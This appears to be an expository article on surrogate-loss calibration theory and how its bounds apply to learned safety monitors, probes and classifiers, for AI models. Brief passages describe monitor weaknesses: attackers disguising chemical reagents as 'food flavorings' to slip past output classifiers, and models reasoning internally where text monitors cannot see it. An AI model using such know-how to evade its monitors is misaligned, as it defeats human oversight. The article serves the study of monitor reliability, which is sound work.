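# Surrogate-loss calibration and the error of learned monitors for AI systems

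## Monitors trained as classifiers, and the error that matters

Surrogate-loss calibration is a topic in statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples. It relates the smooth loss that training reduces to the error rate of the resulting classifier. Training uses a smooth loss because the error rate is very hard to minimise directly, so a guarantee about the loss is useful only if it implies a guarantee about the error rate. Statisticians worked out the core of the theory in the early 2000s with support vector machines and boosting in mind. The same mathematics applies to many of the monitors that AI developers now run alongside their language models.

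A monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to an answer) and flags some of them, usually as harmful or deceptive. After a flag, the developer may block the response, send the conversation to a human reviewer, or run a slower and more expensive classifier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should catch. It also says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

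Some monitors already run on real traffic. Google DeepMind has put probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) calls probes fragile when inputs differ from the training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of probes and larger classifiers that screens for help with weapons of mass destruction. In 1,700 hours of testing, testers found no single attack that drew out all eight target answers in the detail an unprotected model would give, though the researchers acknowledge that no defence is perfectly robust.

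Some monitors are not trained on labelled examples. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to judge the safety of the conversation after each of its responses. Anthropic has used this method since June as an additional layer of defence. Monitors that read activations have a separate advantage because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that reads only the text may therefore catch less and less, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

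### Training a probe

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to catch prompts that seek information about building biological weapons. Claude models wrote the initial set of about 70,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, by following a list of permitted and restricted content. The researchers then varied these prompts with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages.

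A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long vector at every layer. The simplest probe takes one layer and averages the vectors over the whole prompt $x$. That gives a single vector $\bar h(x)$, and from it a score:

$$f(x) = w^\top \bar h(x) + b$$

Training sets only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$, converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as an estimated probability of harm. The training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log \sigma(f(x))$ for a harmful prompt and $-\log(1-\sigma(f(x)))$ for a harmless one. A harmful prompt with an estimated probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01, and one with an estimated probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Ordinary logistic regression fits the probe by finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimize the total loss over the training set plus a penalty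 on large weights.

A monitor flags anything that scores above a threshold, and developers rarely leave that threshold where training would put it. For one of their classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose the threshold at which it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted mix of error rates on validation data.

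Real probes depart from this recipe in ways that affect any guarantee. Averaging over the prompt works badly when the dangerous part is a small fraction of a long text. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore trained a probe on averages, but at test time they scored every token, ran a moving average along the prompt in which each new token had weight one half, and took the highest value. The function that flags prompts is therefore not the one whose cross-entropy they minimised. A small training loss for the averaged score guarantees nothing about the moving-average score, and one would have to compute the loss of that score separately.

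A probe that monitors a response as it is generated must score every token, but the label applies to the whole exchange. Plain cross-entropy at each token would therefore penalise the probe for scoring a harmless opening as harmless if the response later became harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues smooth the scores over a window of tokens and use a loss that gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the verdict, and they report that this was crucial for performance. A guarantee for their probe would have to start from this weighted loss rather than plain cross-entropy.

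### The error rate and its stand-in

The label is $y = +1$ for a harmful exchange and $y = -1$ for a benign one, and the monitor flags an exchange when its score $f(x)$ is above 0. The same theory covers any other threshold once it is subtracted from the score, but the shifted score has a different training loss. The margin $y f(x)$ is positive when the verdict is right. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and its average over a distribution of exchanges is the risk $R(f)$, or error rate.

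Why not train on the 0-1 loss and be done with it? Nudge the weights of a probe slightly and usually no verdict changes, so the error rate gives a training algorithm no hint about which way to go. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), note that minimising the error rate on a sample is computationally intractable for many families of classifiers. The usual way out is a surrogate loss $\varphi$, a function of the margin that is easy to minimise. Its average is the surrogate risk:

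$$R_\varphi(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\varphi(Y f(X))]$$

Cross-entropy is a surrogate of this kind. With labels of $+1$ and $-1$, its two cases can be written as one formula, $\varphi(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$, called the logistic loss. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-m)$. For two wrong verdicts with margins of $-0.2$ and $-2$, the 0-1 loss is the same, but the logistic loss is 0.80 for the first and 2.13 for the second.

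No classifier can avoid every error. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that an exchange is harmful given $x$, everything the monitor can read about it. The best rule flags the exchange when $\eta(x)$ is above one half, and it is still wrong with probability $\min(\eta(x), 1-\eta(x))$. The average of this probability over all inputs is the Bayes risk, $R^*$. A classifier's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest achievable risk under the same loss. This is $R(f) - R^*$ for the error rate and $R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$ for the surrogate. Each input on which the monitor's decision differs from the best rule's adds $|2\eta(x)-1|$ to the excess error rate, weighted by how often the input occurs, so wrong decisions add little when $\eta(x)$ is close to one half.

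The Bayes risk depends on what the monitor reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". A classifier that reads only the output may face text that could be a real recipe, and training cannot remove that ambiguity. Showing it the prompt as well can only lower the Bayes risk. In their tests, a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs, had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attack queries. A classifier that read each output together with its input had 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate per query. Two is a small count, though, and the output classifier in the older pair was also a smaller model, so the extra context may not explain the whole difference.

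The error rate mixes two kinds of mistake. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign exchanges that the monitor flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful ones that it misses. With a base rate $\pi$, the share of all traffic that is harmful,

$$R(f) = \pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

Published figures for monitors are easy to misread. The production system of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial run. This flag rate counts both correct and false flags. When harm is rare, it is approximately an upper bound on the false positive rate, but it does not measure how much harm the system missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 catches 78% of potentially harmful conversations at a 1% false positive rate, but "potentially harmful" there means that a stronger classifier flagged them.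 The 78% therefore does not account for harmful conversations that both classifiers missed.

Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random benign one (a tie counts as half). AUROC measures how well the scores rank cases across all thresholds, so it can be high even when a monitor performs badly at the threshold a developer needs. A monitor that catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 1%, and everything after that, has an AUROC of 0.99, but it is useless to a developer who can tolerate false alarms on at most one benign prompt in a thousand. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues computed the area on a logarithmic scale, over false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

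### Three types of exchange

To illustrate these quantities, suppose exchanges come in three types, and the monitor cannot distinguish between two exchanges of the same type. Type A looks like everyday use, type B is ambiguous, and type C looks like an attack. The threshold is 0.

| Type | Frequency | $\eta$ | Score | Verdict | Monitor's error | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
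| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | −2 | pass | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.2 | flag | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | +2 | flag | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The Bayes risk is 0.15 and the monitor's error is 0.21, so the excess is 0.06. All of the excess comes from type B, where the score of +0.2 corresponds to an estimated probability of 55% but the true probability is 40%. The per-input formula gives the same excess, $0.3 \times |2 \times 0.4 - 1| = 0.06$.

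Harmful exchanges make up 31% of this population, far more than in any real service. The monitor flags 29% of benign exchanges and misses 3% of harmful ones. The rule with the lowest error rate lets type B pass, flagging only 3% of benign exchanges but missing 42% of harmful ones. A safety team might well prefer the monitor despite its higher error rate, because the 0-1 loss weights missed attacks and false alarms equally, while the team considers missed attacks worse.

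The monitor's AUROC is 0.91. Its ranking is ideal because the scores rise with $\eta$, but type B falls on the wrong side of the threshold, which causes the excess error. Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 would give the best rule and reduce the error to 0.15 without changing the AUROC.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this subject, and the same population shows that neither implies the other. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, at every $\eta$ other than one half, the lowest average loss for a score with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest for any score. A fitted monitor is probability-calibrated if its probabilities match the actual rates of harm, so that 70% of the exchanges to which it gives a 70% chance of harm are harmful. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, and its ideal scores here, −1 for types A and B and +1 for type C, give the best verdict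 for every exchange. But a sigmoid converts −1 to a 27% chance of harm, and only 16% of type A and B exchanges taken together are harmful. A monitor that assigns every exchange a 31% chance of harm is perfectly probability-calibrated, but it flags nothing and its error is 0.31.

### From training loss to deployed error

Let $P$ be the population that the training cases come from and $Q$ the population that the monitor meets in use. The error in deployment is then

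$$R_Q(f) = R_P^* + \big(R_P(f) - R_P^*\big) + \big(R_Q(f) - R_P(f)\big).$$

This holds without any assumptions because the added terms cancel. The first term is the Bayes risk on $P$. Better training cannot reduce it, but giving the monitor more to read can. The second term is the excess error on $P$, which is 0.06 in the example. The third is the change in error from $P$ to $Q$. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero when the two populations are the same.

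Calibration theory deals with the second term. For a classification-calibrated surrogate, a small excess surrogate risk forces the excess error to be small too, at an exchange rate given by a function called the ψ-transform. That moves the question to the excess surrogate risk on $P$. Suppose that training searches a restricted set $H$ of classifiers, such as all linear probes on one layer, that $\hat f$ has the lowest surrogate loss in $H$ on the training sample, and that the algorithm actually stops at $f$. Then

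$$R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^* = \big[R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi(\hat f)\big] + \big[R_\varphi(\hat f) - \inf_{g \in H} R_\varphi(g)\big] + \big[\inf_{g \in H} R_\varphi(g) - R_\varphi^*\big].$$

The brackets hold, in order, the optimisation error, the estimation error from having a finite sample, and the approximation error from the limits of $H$. Bartlett and colleagues work with the last two. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added approximate optimisation because computing time becomes the bottleneck with very large datasets. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) recounts their argument that a rough minimum over all the data can beat a precise minimum over part of it. The optimisation error can be negative, since $\hat f$ is best on the sample and some other classifier may do better on the population.

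Optimisation error is usually the smallest concern for a linear probe, because the logistic loss is convex in the weights and a standard solver gets very close to the minimum. Approximation error is a greater concern. If $x$ is the full prompt, the information that averaging over tokens discards counts as approximation error, and more data of the same kind will not recover it.

With fresh labelled exchanges from $P$, a developer can estimate the sum of the first two terms, the Bayes risk and the excess risk, by counting the monitor's mistakes, without using the theory. The count alone can't separate the two terms, which matters because they have different remedies. Giving the monitor more to read can lower a high Bayes risk, while a high excess risk calls for better training or a richer $H$.

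The third term is seldom zero in practice. Half of the training prompts in the biological-weapons study were harmful, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of real traffic. Their test set also included disguises absent from training and prompts from human attackers. Besides the probes, they tested classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of a large language model. On data like the training data, these had much higher loss than fully retrained classifiers with the same test performance, and similar loss to much smaller models that did far worse on the test. The researchers attribute this to the larger underlying model generalising better to unfamiliar inputs, which would put the difference in the third term. The change of metric may also contribute, because cross-entropy penalises badly scaled scores, while the area under a curve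 depends only on their order.

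## How surrogate loss bounds classification error

A surrogate loss bound limits how far a monitor's error rate can be above the Bayes risk, given how far its surrogate risk is above the lowest possible value. Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, showed that for convex losses the excess error is at most a constant times a power of the excess surrogate risk. Two years later, Bartlett and colleagues found the best general bound for any nonnegative loss, convex or not, by analyzing the loss at a single input and then averaging over the population.

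### The loss at a single input

Take an input that is harmful with probability $\eta$, and let the monitor give it a score $\alpha$. The margin is $\alpha$ if the exchange turns out to be harmful and $-\alpha$ if it turns out to be benign. The expected surrogate loss at this input is therefore

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

Write $H(\eta)$ for the lowest value that any score can reach, and $H^-(\eta)$ for the lowest value among scores that lie on the wrong side of the threshold or exactly on it:

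$$H(\eta) = \inf_{\alpha} C_\eta(\alpha), \qquad H^-(\eta) = \inf_{\alpha(2\eta-1)\le 0} C_\eta(\alpha).$$

An unrestricted classifier can have the best score at each input separately, so the optimal surrogate risk $R_\varphi^*$ is the average of $H(\eta(X))$ over the population. Classification calibration means that $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ whenever $\eta \ne \tfrac12$.

Type B in the three-type example has $\eta = 0.4$. Under the logistic loss its best score is $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, about −0.41, with an expected loss of 0.673 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms). Among scores of zero or more, the best is zero, with an expected loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.693. A wrong verdict on type B therefore raises the expected loss at least 0.020 nats above its minimum. The monitor's actual score of +0.2 has an expected loss of 0.718.

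A wrong verdict also adds $\theta = |2\eta - 1|$ to the error at that input, which is 0.2 for type B. The next function gives the minimum surrogate cost of a wrong verdict in terms of the error it adds:

$$\tilde\psi(\theta) = H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

The ψ-transform $\psi$ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $\tilde\psi$. For a convex calibrated loss, the two functions are equal. The convexity of $\psi$ lets the proof move from single inputs to an average.

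### The theorem and its proof

For every nonnegative loss, every classifier $f$ and every population,

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*.$$

Let $W$ be the event that the monitor's verdict on a random input differs from the best rule's, and let $\mathbf{1}_W$ be 1 when that happens and 0 otherwise. The excess error is the average of $\mathbf{1}_W|2\eta(X)-1|$, by the per-input formula of the previous section. With $\eta$ short for $\eta(X)$, the proof is one chain:

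$$
\begin{aligned}
\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) &= \psi\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_W\,|2\eta-1|]\big)\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_W\,\psi(|2\eta-1|)\big]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_W\,(H^-(\eta)-H(\eta))\big]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_W\,(C_\eta(f(X))-H(\eta))\big]\\
&\le \mathbb{E}\big[C_\eta(f(X))-H(\eta)\big] = R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*.
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function) and from $\psi(0)=0, which means that inputs with the right verdict contribute nothing. The third line follows because $\psi$ never exceeds $\tilde\psi$, and $\tilde\psi(|2\eta-1|)$ is by definition $H^-(\eta)-H(\eta)$. The fourth follows because the monitor's score on $W$ is a wrong-side score, and every wrong-side score has an expected loss of at least $H^-(\eta)$. The last line adds back the inputs with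 the right verdict. Their excess loss can't be negative, so the total can't decrease.

Zhang had used much the same argument with a power function in place of $\psi$, and said he had made no special effort to get the tightest bound. Bartlett and colleagues showed that $\psi$ cannot be improved. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, they constructed a population and a classifier whose excess error is exactly $\theta$ and whose excess surrogate risk is as close to $\psi(\theta)$ as one likes.

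Suppose every exchange looks the same to the monitor, 65.4% of exchanges are harmful, and the monitor gives each one a score of exactly 0, so that everything passes. Its excess error is 0.308, and its excess surrogate risk under the logistic loss is 0.048 nats. Any general bound that limited excess error to less than 0.308 at 0.048 nats would be false for this population. This case is unusual because all the traffic is equally ambiguous and the monitor scores all of it exactly at the threshold. Most monitors will do better than the bound, but we can't tell by how much from the excess surrogate risk alone.

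When $\tilde\psi$ is not convex, the worst case needs two kinds of input. Bartlett and colleagues give a step-shaped loss for which $\tilde\psi(0.5)$ is 1.75 but $\psi(0.5)$ is 1.5. A population reaches the lower value if half its inputs are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, half are certain to be harmful, and the classifier has the wrong sign on all the certain ones. Its excess error is 0.5, and the uncertain inputs add nothing to the excess error or the excess surrogate loss.

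A bound of this kind is useful exactly when the loss is calibrated. If it is, $\psi(\theta)$ is positive for every positive $\theta$, so for any population, a sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches $R_\varphi^*$ has an error rate that approaches $R^*$. If the loss is not calibrated, there is some $\eta$ at which scores on the wrong side get arbitrarily close to the minimum loss. On a population consisting of a single input with that $\eta$, training could bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum and still leave the verdict wrong.

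### A test for convex losses

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss is classification-calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at a margin of zero and its slope there is negative.

To see why this is enough, differentiate the expected loss at a score of 0. The slope is $(2\eta-1)\,\varphi'(0)$. If $\eta$ is above one half and $\varphi'(0)$ is negative, the expected loss is falling as the score passes through zero, so some positive score does better than zero. A convex function that is falling at zero is at least as high everywhere to the left, so no negative score does better than zero. The best wrong-side score is then zero itself, which gives $H^-(\eta) = \varphi(0)$ and a simpler formula for the transform:

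$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

The differentiability condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer wants to penalize wrong verdicts more than narrowly right ones, and uses $e^{-2m}$ for margins $m$ of zero or less and $e^{-m}$ for positive margins. This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero, where the slope jumps from −2 to −1. For type B, where $\eta$ is 0.4, the expected loss rises at a rate of 0.8 as the score moves right from zero and at a rate of 0.2 as it moves left, so the best score is 0. The same happens at every $\eta$ between one third and two thirds. Perfect training would therefore leave all these inputs on the threshold, where the verdict depends on how the developer breaks ties.

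Calibration does not require convexity. The loss $1-\tanh(km)$, for a positive constant $k$, is S-shaped and therefore not convex. Its expected value at a score $\alpha$ is $1+(1-2\eta)\tanh(k\alpha)$, which keeps falling as the score moves further to the correct side, so the loss is calibrated. Its ψ-transform is $\theta$. The drawback is computational, because a standard solver is not guaranteed to find the minimum of a non-convex training objective.

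### The transform for common losses

In the table, $h(\eta) = -\eta\ln\eta - (1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$ is the binary entropy.

| Loss | $\varphi(m)$ | Best score at $\eta$ | $H(\eta)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ for $0\le\theta\le1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | $+1$ or $-1$ | $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | $\theta$ |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,1-m)^2$ | $2\eta-1$ | $4\eta(1-\eta)$ | $\theta^2$ |
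| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $h(\eta)$ | $\ln 2 - h\!\left(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$ |

The hinge loss has a linear transform, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of at most 0.01. For the logistic loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$, and inverting this gives

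$$R(f) - R^* \le \sqrt{2\,\big(R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*\big)}.$$

An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 nats therefore allows an excess classification error of up to 0.14. To halve this upper bound, a developer has to cut the excess surrogate risk to a quarter.

Zhang derives the quadratic by showing that, at each input, the excess logistic loss equals the relative entropy between the true probability $\eta$ and the monitor's estimate $\sigma(f)$, which is at least $2(\eta-\sigma(f))^2$. At a score of 0, the estimate is one half, so the excess loss is at least $2(\eta-\tfrac12)^2 = \theta^2/2$.

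The same inequality implies that when excess logistic risk is small, the estimated probabilities are close to the true ones on average. The ψ-transform does not show this advantage of the logistic loss. Hinge-loss scores do not provide this information about the true probabilities, which Zhang considers a significant disadvantage. This matters a good deal for monitors because developers usually move the threshold after training, and the theorem as stated covers only the threshold at which $\eta$ is one half.

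### The bound on the three-type example

The logistic loss of the monitor from the previous section breaks down as follows, in nats.

| Type | Frequency | Score | Expected loss | Lowest possible | Excess × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −2 | 0.167 | 0.098 | 0.0344 |
| B | 0.3 | +0.2 | 0.718 | 0.673 | 0.0135 |
| C | 0.2 | +2 | 0.327 | 0.325 | 0.0004 |
| Whole population | 1.0 | | 0.364 | 0.316 | 0.048 |

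The excess surrogate risk is 0.048 nats, so the excess error is at most $\sqrt{2\times0.048}$, or about 0.31. The true excess error is 0.06, about a fifth of the bound.

Putting numbers into the proof shows where the bound loses its precision. The four successive quantities are:

- $\psi$ of the true excess error: 0.0018
- after Jensen's inequality: 0.0060
- with the monitor's actual score on type B in place of the best wrong-side score: 0.0135
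- with the inputs that have the right verdict added back: 0.048

The three steps lose factors of roughly 3.4, 2.2 and 3.6. The last factor arises because over 70% of the monitor's excess loss comes from type A exchanges, which it classifies correctly. The monitor estimates a 12% chance of harm for type A when the true chance is 2%, but this error doesn't affect which exchanges it flags.

The theorem allows the bound to use a different loss from the one used in training. With the hinge loss, the same three scores have an excess surrogate risk of 0.102, so the excess error is at most 0.102 instead of 0.31. Halving every score lowers the hinge bound to 0.066, very close to the true excess error, without changing any verdict. A large bound from the logistic loss may therefore reflect the loss and the scale of the scores more than any fault in the monitor.

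The example also shows a mistake in an earlier conference paper. *Large margin classifiers*, by Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, lists the transform of the logistic loss as $\theta$, the same as for the hinge loss. If that were right, the monitor's excess error could not exceed its surrogate excess of 0.048, but the excess error is 0.06. The entropy formula in the table above is correct.

### When few inputs are ambiguous

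The worst case for the logistic loss has every input fairly close to $\eta=\tfrac12$, where a wrong verdict costs little surrogate loss. If the population has few such inputs, a better bound is possible. The usual way to express this is the low-noise condition, which Bartlett and colleagues take from Mammen and Tsybakov. It requires that for some constants $c$ and $a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1, every classifier satisfies

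$$\Pr(W) \le c\,\big(R(f)-R^*\big)^{a}.$$

The condition requires a classifier that disagrees with the best rule on many inputs to have a higher error than that rule. With $a=0$ and $c=1$ it holds for every population and so adds nothing. With $a=1$ it holds exactly when $|2\eta(X)-1|$ is at least $1/c$ at practically every input, which keeps $\eta(X)$ at least a fixed distance from one half. For the logistic loss, their refined theorem bounds the excess error by a constant times the excess surrogate risk to the power $1/(2-a)$. As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the exponent rises from one half, a square-root rate, to one, a linear rate.

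In the three-type example $|2\eta-1|$ is 0.96, 0.2 and 0.8, so the condition holds with $a=1$ and $c=5$. A direct argument gives the best constant. Since $\psi$ is convex and starts from zero, the ratio $\psi(\theta)/\theta$ never decreases as $\theta$ grows. Every wrong verdict therefore costs at least $\psi(0.2)/0.2$, or about 0.10 nats, per unit of error that it adds. The excess error is then at most 9.9 times the excess surrogate risk. (The refined theorem, which has to cover every value of $a$, gives a factor of 40.)

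| Excess surrogate risk (nats) | General bound on excess error | Bound given $\lvert 2\eta-1\rvert \ge 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.048 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.0099 |

At the monitor's excess loss of 0.048 nats, the linear bound is worse than the general one. The two bounds cross at $\psi(0.2)$, about 0.020 nats, and the extra assumption helps only below that point. The linear rate therefore helps only when the monitor is already nearly optimal, and the more ambiguous the hardest inputs are, the closer to optimal it has to be.

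Zhang gave an early version of this refinement that does not require every input to be clear-cut. It applies the square-root bound to inputs whose class probability is near one half and the linear bound to the rest. If only type B is treated as ambiguous, the bound for the example is 0.29, slightly better than 0.31. Using it requires knowing how much of the excess loss comes from the ambiguous inputs.

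A developer would probably struggle to verify any of these conditions, because they concern $\eta$, which nobody observes. Ambiguous exchanges are also a normal part of monitoring, partly because some attackers create them on purpose.

### Smooth losses with a linear rate

The other way to get a linear rate is to change the loss, but until recently the options seemed poor. The hinge loss has a linear transform, but its corner at a margin of 1 slows the gradient-based methods used to train neural networks. Smooth losses such as the logistic loss are easier to optimise but have the square-root rate.

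Curvature at zero is what causes the slow rate. For a smooth loss and an input with $\eta = (1+\theta)/2$, the expected loss near a score of zero is approximately

$$\varphi(0) + \theta\,\varphi'(0)\,\alpha + \tfrac12\varphi''(0)\,\alpha^2.$$

When $\theta$ is small, the best score is only slightly above zero, and moving it back to zero raises the loss by very little. Minimising the quadratic gives

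$$\psi(\theta) \approx \frac{\varphi'(0)^2}{2\,\varphi''(0)}\,\theta^2,$$

which is $\theta^2/2$ for the logistic loss, in agreement with the table. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, made this rigorous. They proved that for any convex, twice continuously differentiable loss with a negative slope and positive curvature at zero, the transform lies between two constant multiples of $\theta^2$ near zero. Earlier work had shown that the rate for such losses could be no better than a square root. Mao and colleagues showed that it is exactly a square root, and extended the result to the softmax cross-entropy that developers use to train classifiers with many classes.

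Smoothing the hinge loss does not avoid the problem. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, studied the smoothed version $\tfrac1\gamma\ln(1+e^{\gamma(1-m)})$, which approaches the hinge loss as $\gamma$ grows, and found that more smoothing weakens its link to the error rate. For this loss, the approximation above gives $\psi(\theta)\approx e^{\gamma}\theta^2/(2\gamma)$, which is $1.4\,\theta^2$ at $\gamma=1$ and $15\,\theta^2$ at $\gamma=5$. Less smoothing therefore improves the constant, but at any fixed $\gamma$ the bound on excess error still scales as the square root of the excess surrogate loss when the excesses are small.

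Curvature can also make the surrogate risk converge faster. Bartlett and colleagues showed that with a strictly convex loss, the surrogate risk of the best classifier on a sample can approach its limit at a rate of $1/n$ in the sample size $n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt n$ that standard arguments give. In simulations with ten input variables and up to 10,000 examples, they found rates close to $1/n$ for the more strongly curved losses and about $n^{-0.7}$ for a flatter one. A flatter loss reduces error more per unit of surrogate risk, but its surrogate risk may fall more slowly as data accumulates.

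*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel-Young* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proves that a convex smooth loss can have a linear rate, which many researchers had thought impossible. Since $\psi(\theta)$ equals $\varphi(0)$ minus $H$, the transform is linear near zero whenever $H$ has a corner at $\eta=\tfrac12$. The entropy $h(\eta)$ is rounded there, but the lowest possible error, $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, has a corner. Cao and colleagues add the two and construct the loss that has the sum as its $H$. This loss is convex and smooth, and with two classes the excess error is at most twice the excess surrogate risk. The true class probabilities can also be recovered from the best scores. Earlier researchers had conjectured that no loss could combine these properties.

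Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas for a family of such losses. Each is a straight line of slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, with a smooth curve attached at each end. The logistic version is

$$
\bar\varphi(m) = \begin{cases} 2\ln(1+e^{-1-m}) + 2, & m < -1,\\ 1 - m + 2\ln 2, & -1 \le m \le 1,\\ 2\ln(1+e^{1-m}), & m > 1. \end{cases}
$$

The slopes match where the pieces meet, so the loss is differentiable everywhere. Its curvature at zero is zero, so the square-root theorem does not apply. Its transform, computed from the definition, is $\theta + 2\big(\ln 2 - h(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2})\big)$, the hinge transform plus twice the logistic one. The transform is at least $\theta$, so the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk.

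The best scores under this loss are the best logistic scores moved one unit away from zero. The example monitor would need scores of −3, +1.2 and +3 to represent the same three probabilities. Its excess surrogate risk would then be 0.217, and the bound on its excess error would be 0.22, compared with 0.31 for the logistic loss. With the original scores, the excess surrogate risk is 0.35 and the linear bound is slightly worse than the logistic one, so the improvement depends on training with the new loss, not just evaluating with it.

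Mohri and Zhong confirmed the rates by exact calculation on a single input with $\eta$ slightly above one half. They also varied the half-width $\tau$ of the straight section. The bound becomes the excess surrogate risk divided by $\tau$, so it weakens as the section shrinks. At $\tau = 10^{-5}$, the results matched those for the logistic loss.

Their objection that the 2025 construction needs a non-standard rule to turn scores into verdicts seems overstated, because Cao and colleagues prove that for ordinary classification the entropy-based version picks the class with the highest score. The stronger objection is that, outside the two-class case, each gradient step requires solving a small optimisation problem, whereas the linear-core losses have closed formulas.

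### The optimal surrogate risk is unknown

Every bound so far depends on the excess surrogate risk, which a developer can't measure. A developer can estimate the total surrogate risk from labelled exchanges, and in the example it is 0.364 nats. The excess is this total minus $R_\varphi^*$, which is 0.316 nats. But computing $R_\varphi^*$ requires the true $\eta$ at every input, and a developer who knew $\eta$ wouldn't need to train a monitor.

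Training a better monitor for comparison gives only an upper bound on $R_\varphi^*$. If a larger classifier with the same inputs reaches a loss of 0.33, then $R_\varphi^*$ is at most 0.33 and the original monitor's excess loss is at least 0.034. To bound the error from above, we need an upper bound on the excess loss, which requires a lower bound on $R_\varphi^*$. Without further information, the only lower bound is zero, and the theorem then limits the excess error in the example to 0.80, which is too loose to be useful.

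A simpler argument does better. The logistic loss is $\ln 2$ at a margin of zero and higher at every negative margin, so dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives a function that is never below the 0-1 loss. Taking averages,

$$R(f) \le \frac{R_\varphi(f)}{\ln 2}.$$

Bartlett and colleagues show that every calibrated loss can be scaled in this way to lie above the 0-1 loss. Everything in the inequality is measurable, but for the example it gives a bound of $0.364/0.693$, or 53%. The true error rate is 21%, and a monitor that flags nothing would be wrong only 31% of the time. More training would not make the bound useful here, because even a monitor with perfect probabilities has a loss of 0.316 and a bound of 46%, against a true error of 15%. Other losses give slightly lower bounds: 40% for the total hinge loss of the original scores and 48% for the linear-core loss of the rescaled scores.

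The inequality is useful when the monitor's input makes the labels nearly certain. For example, an average loss of 0.01 nats guarantees an error rate below 1.5% on the same population, even if $\eta$ is unknown. When every $\eta$ is 0 or 1, both optimal risks are zero and the inequality coincides with the low-noise bound, since $\psi(1) = \ln 2$ for the logistic loss.

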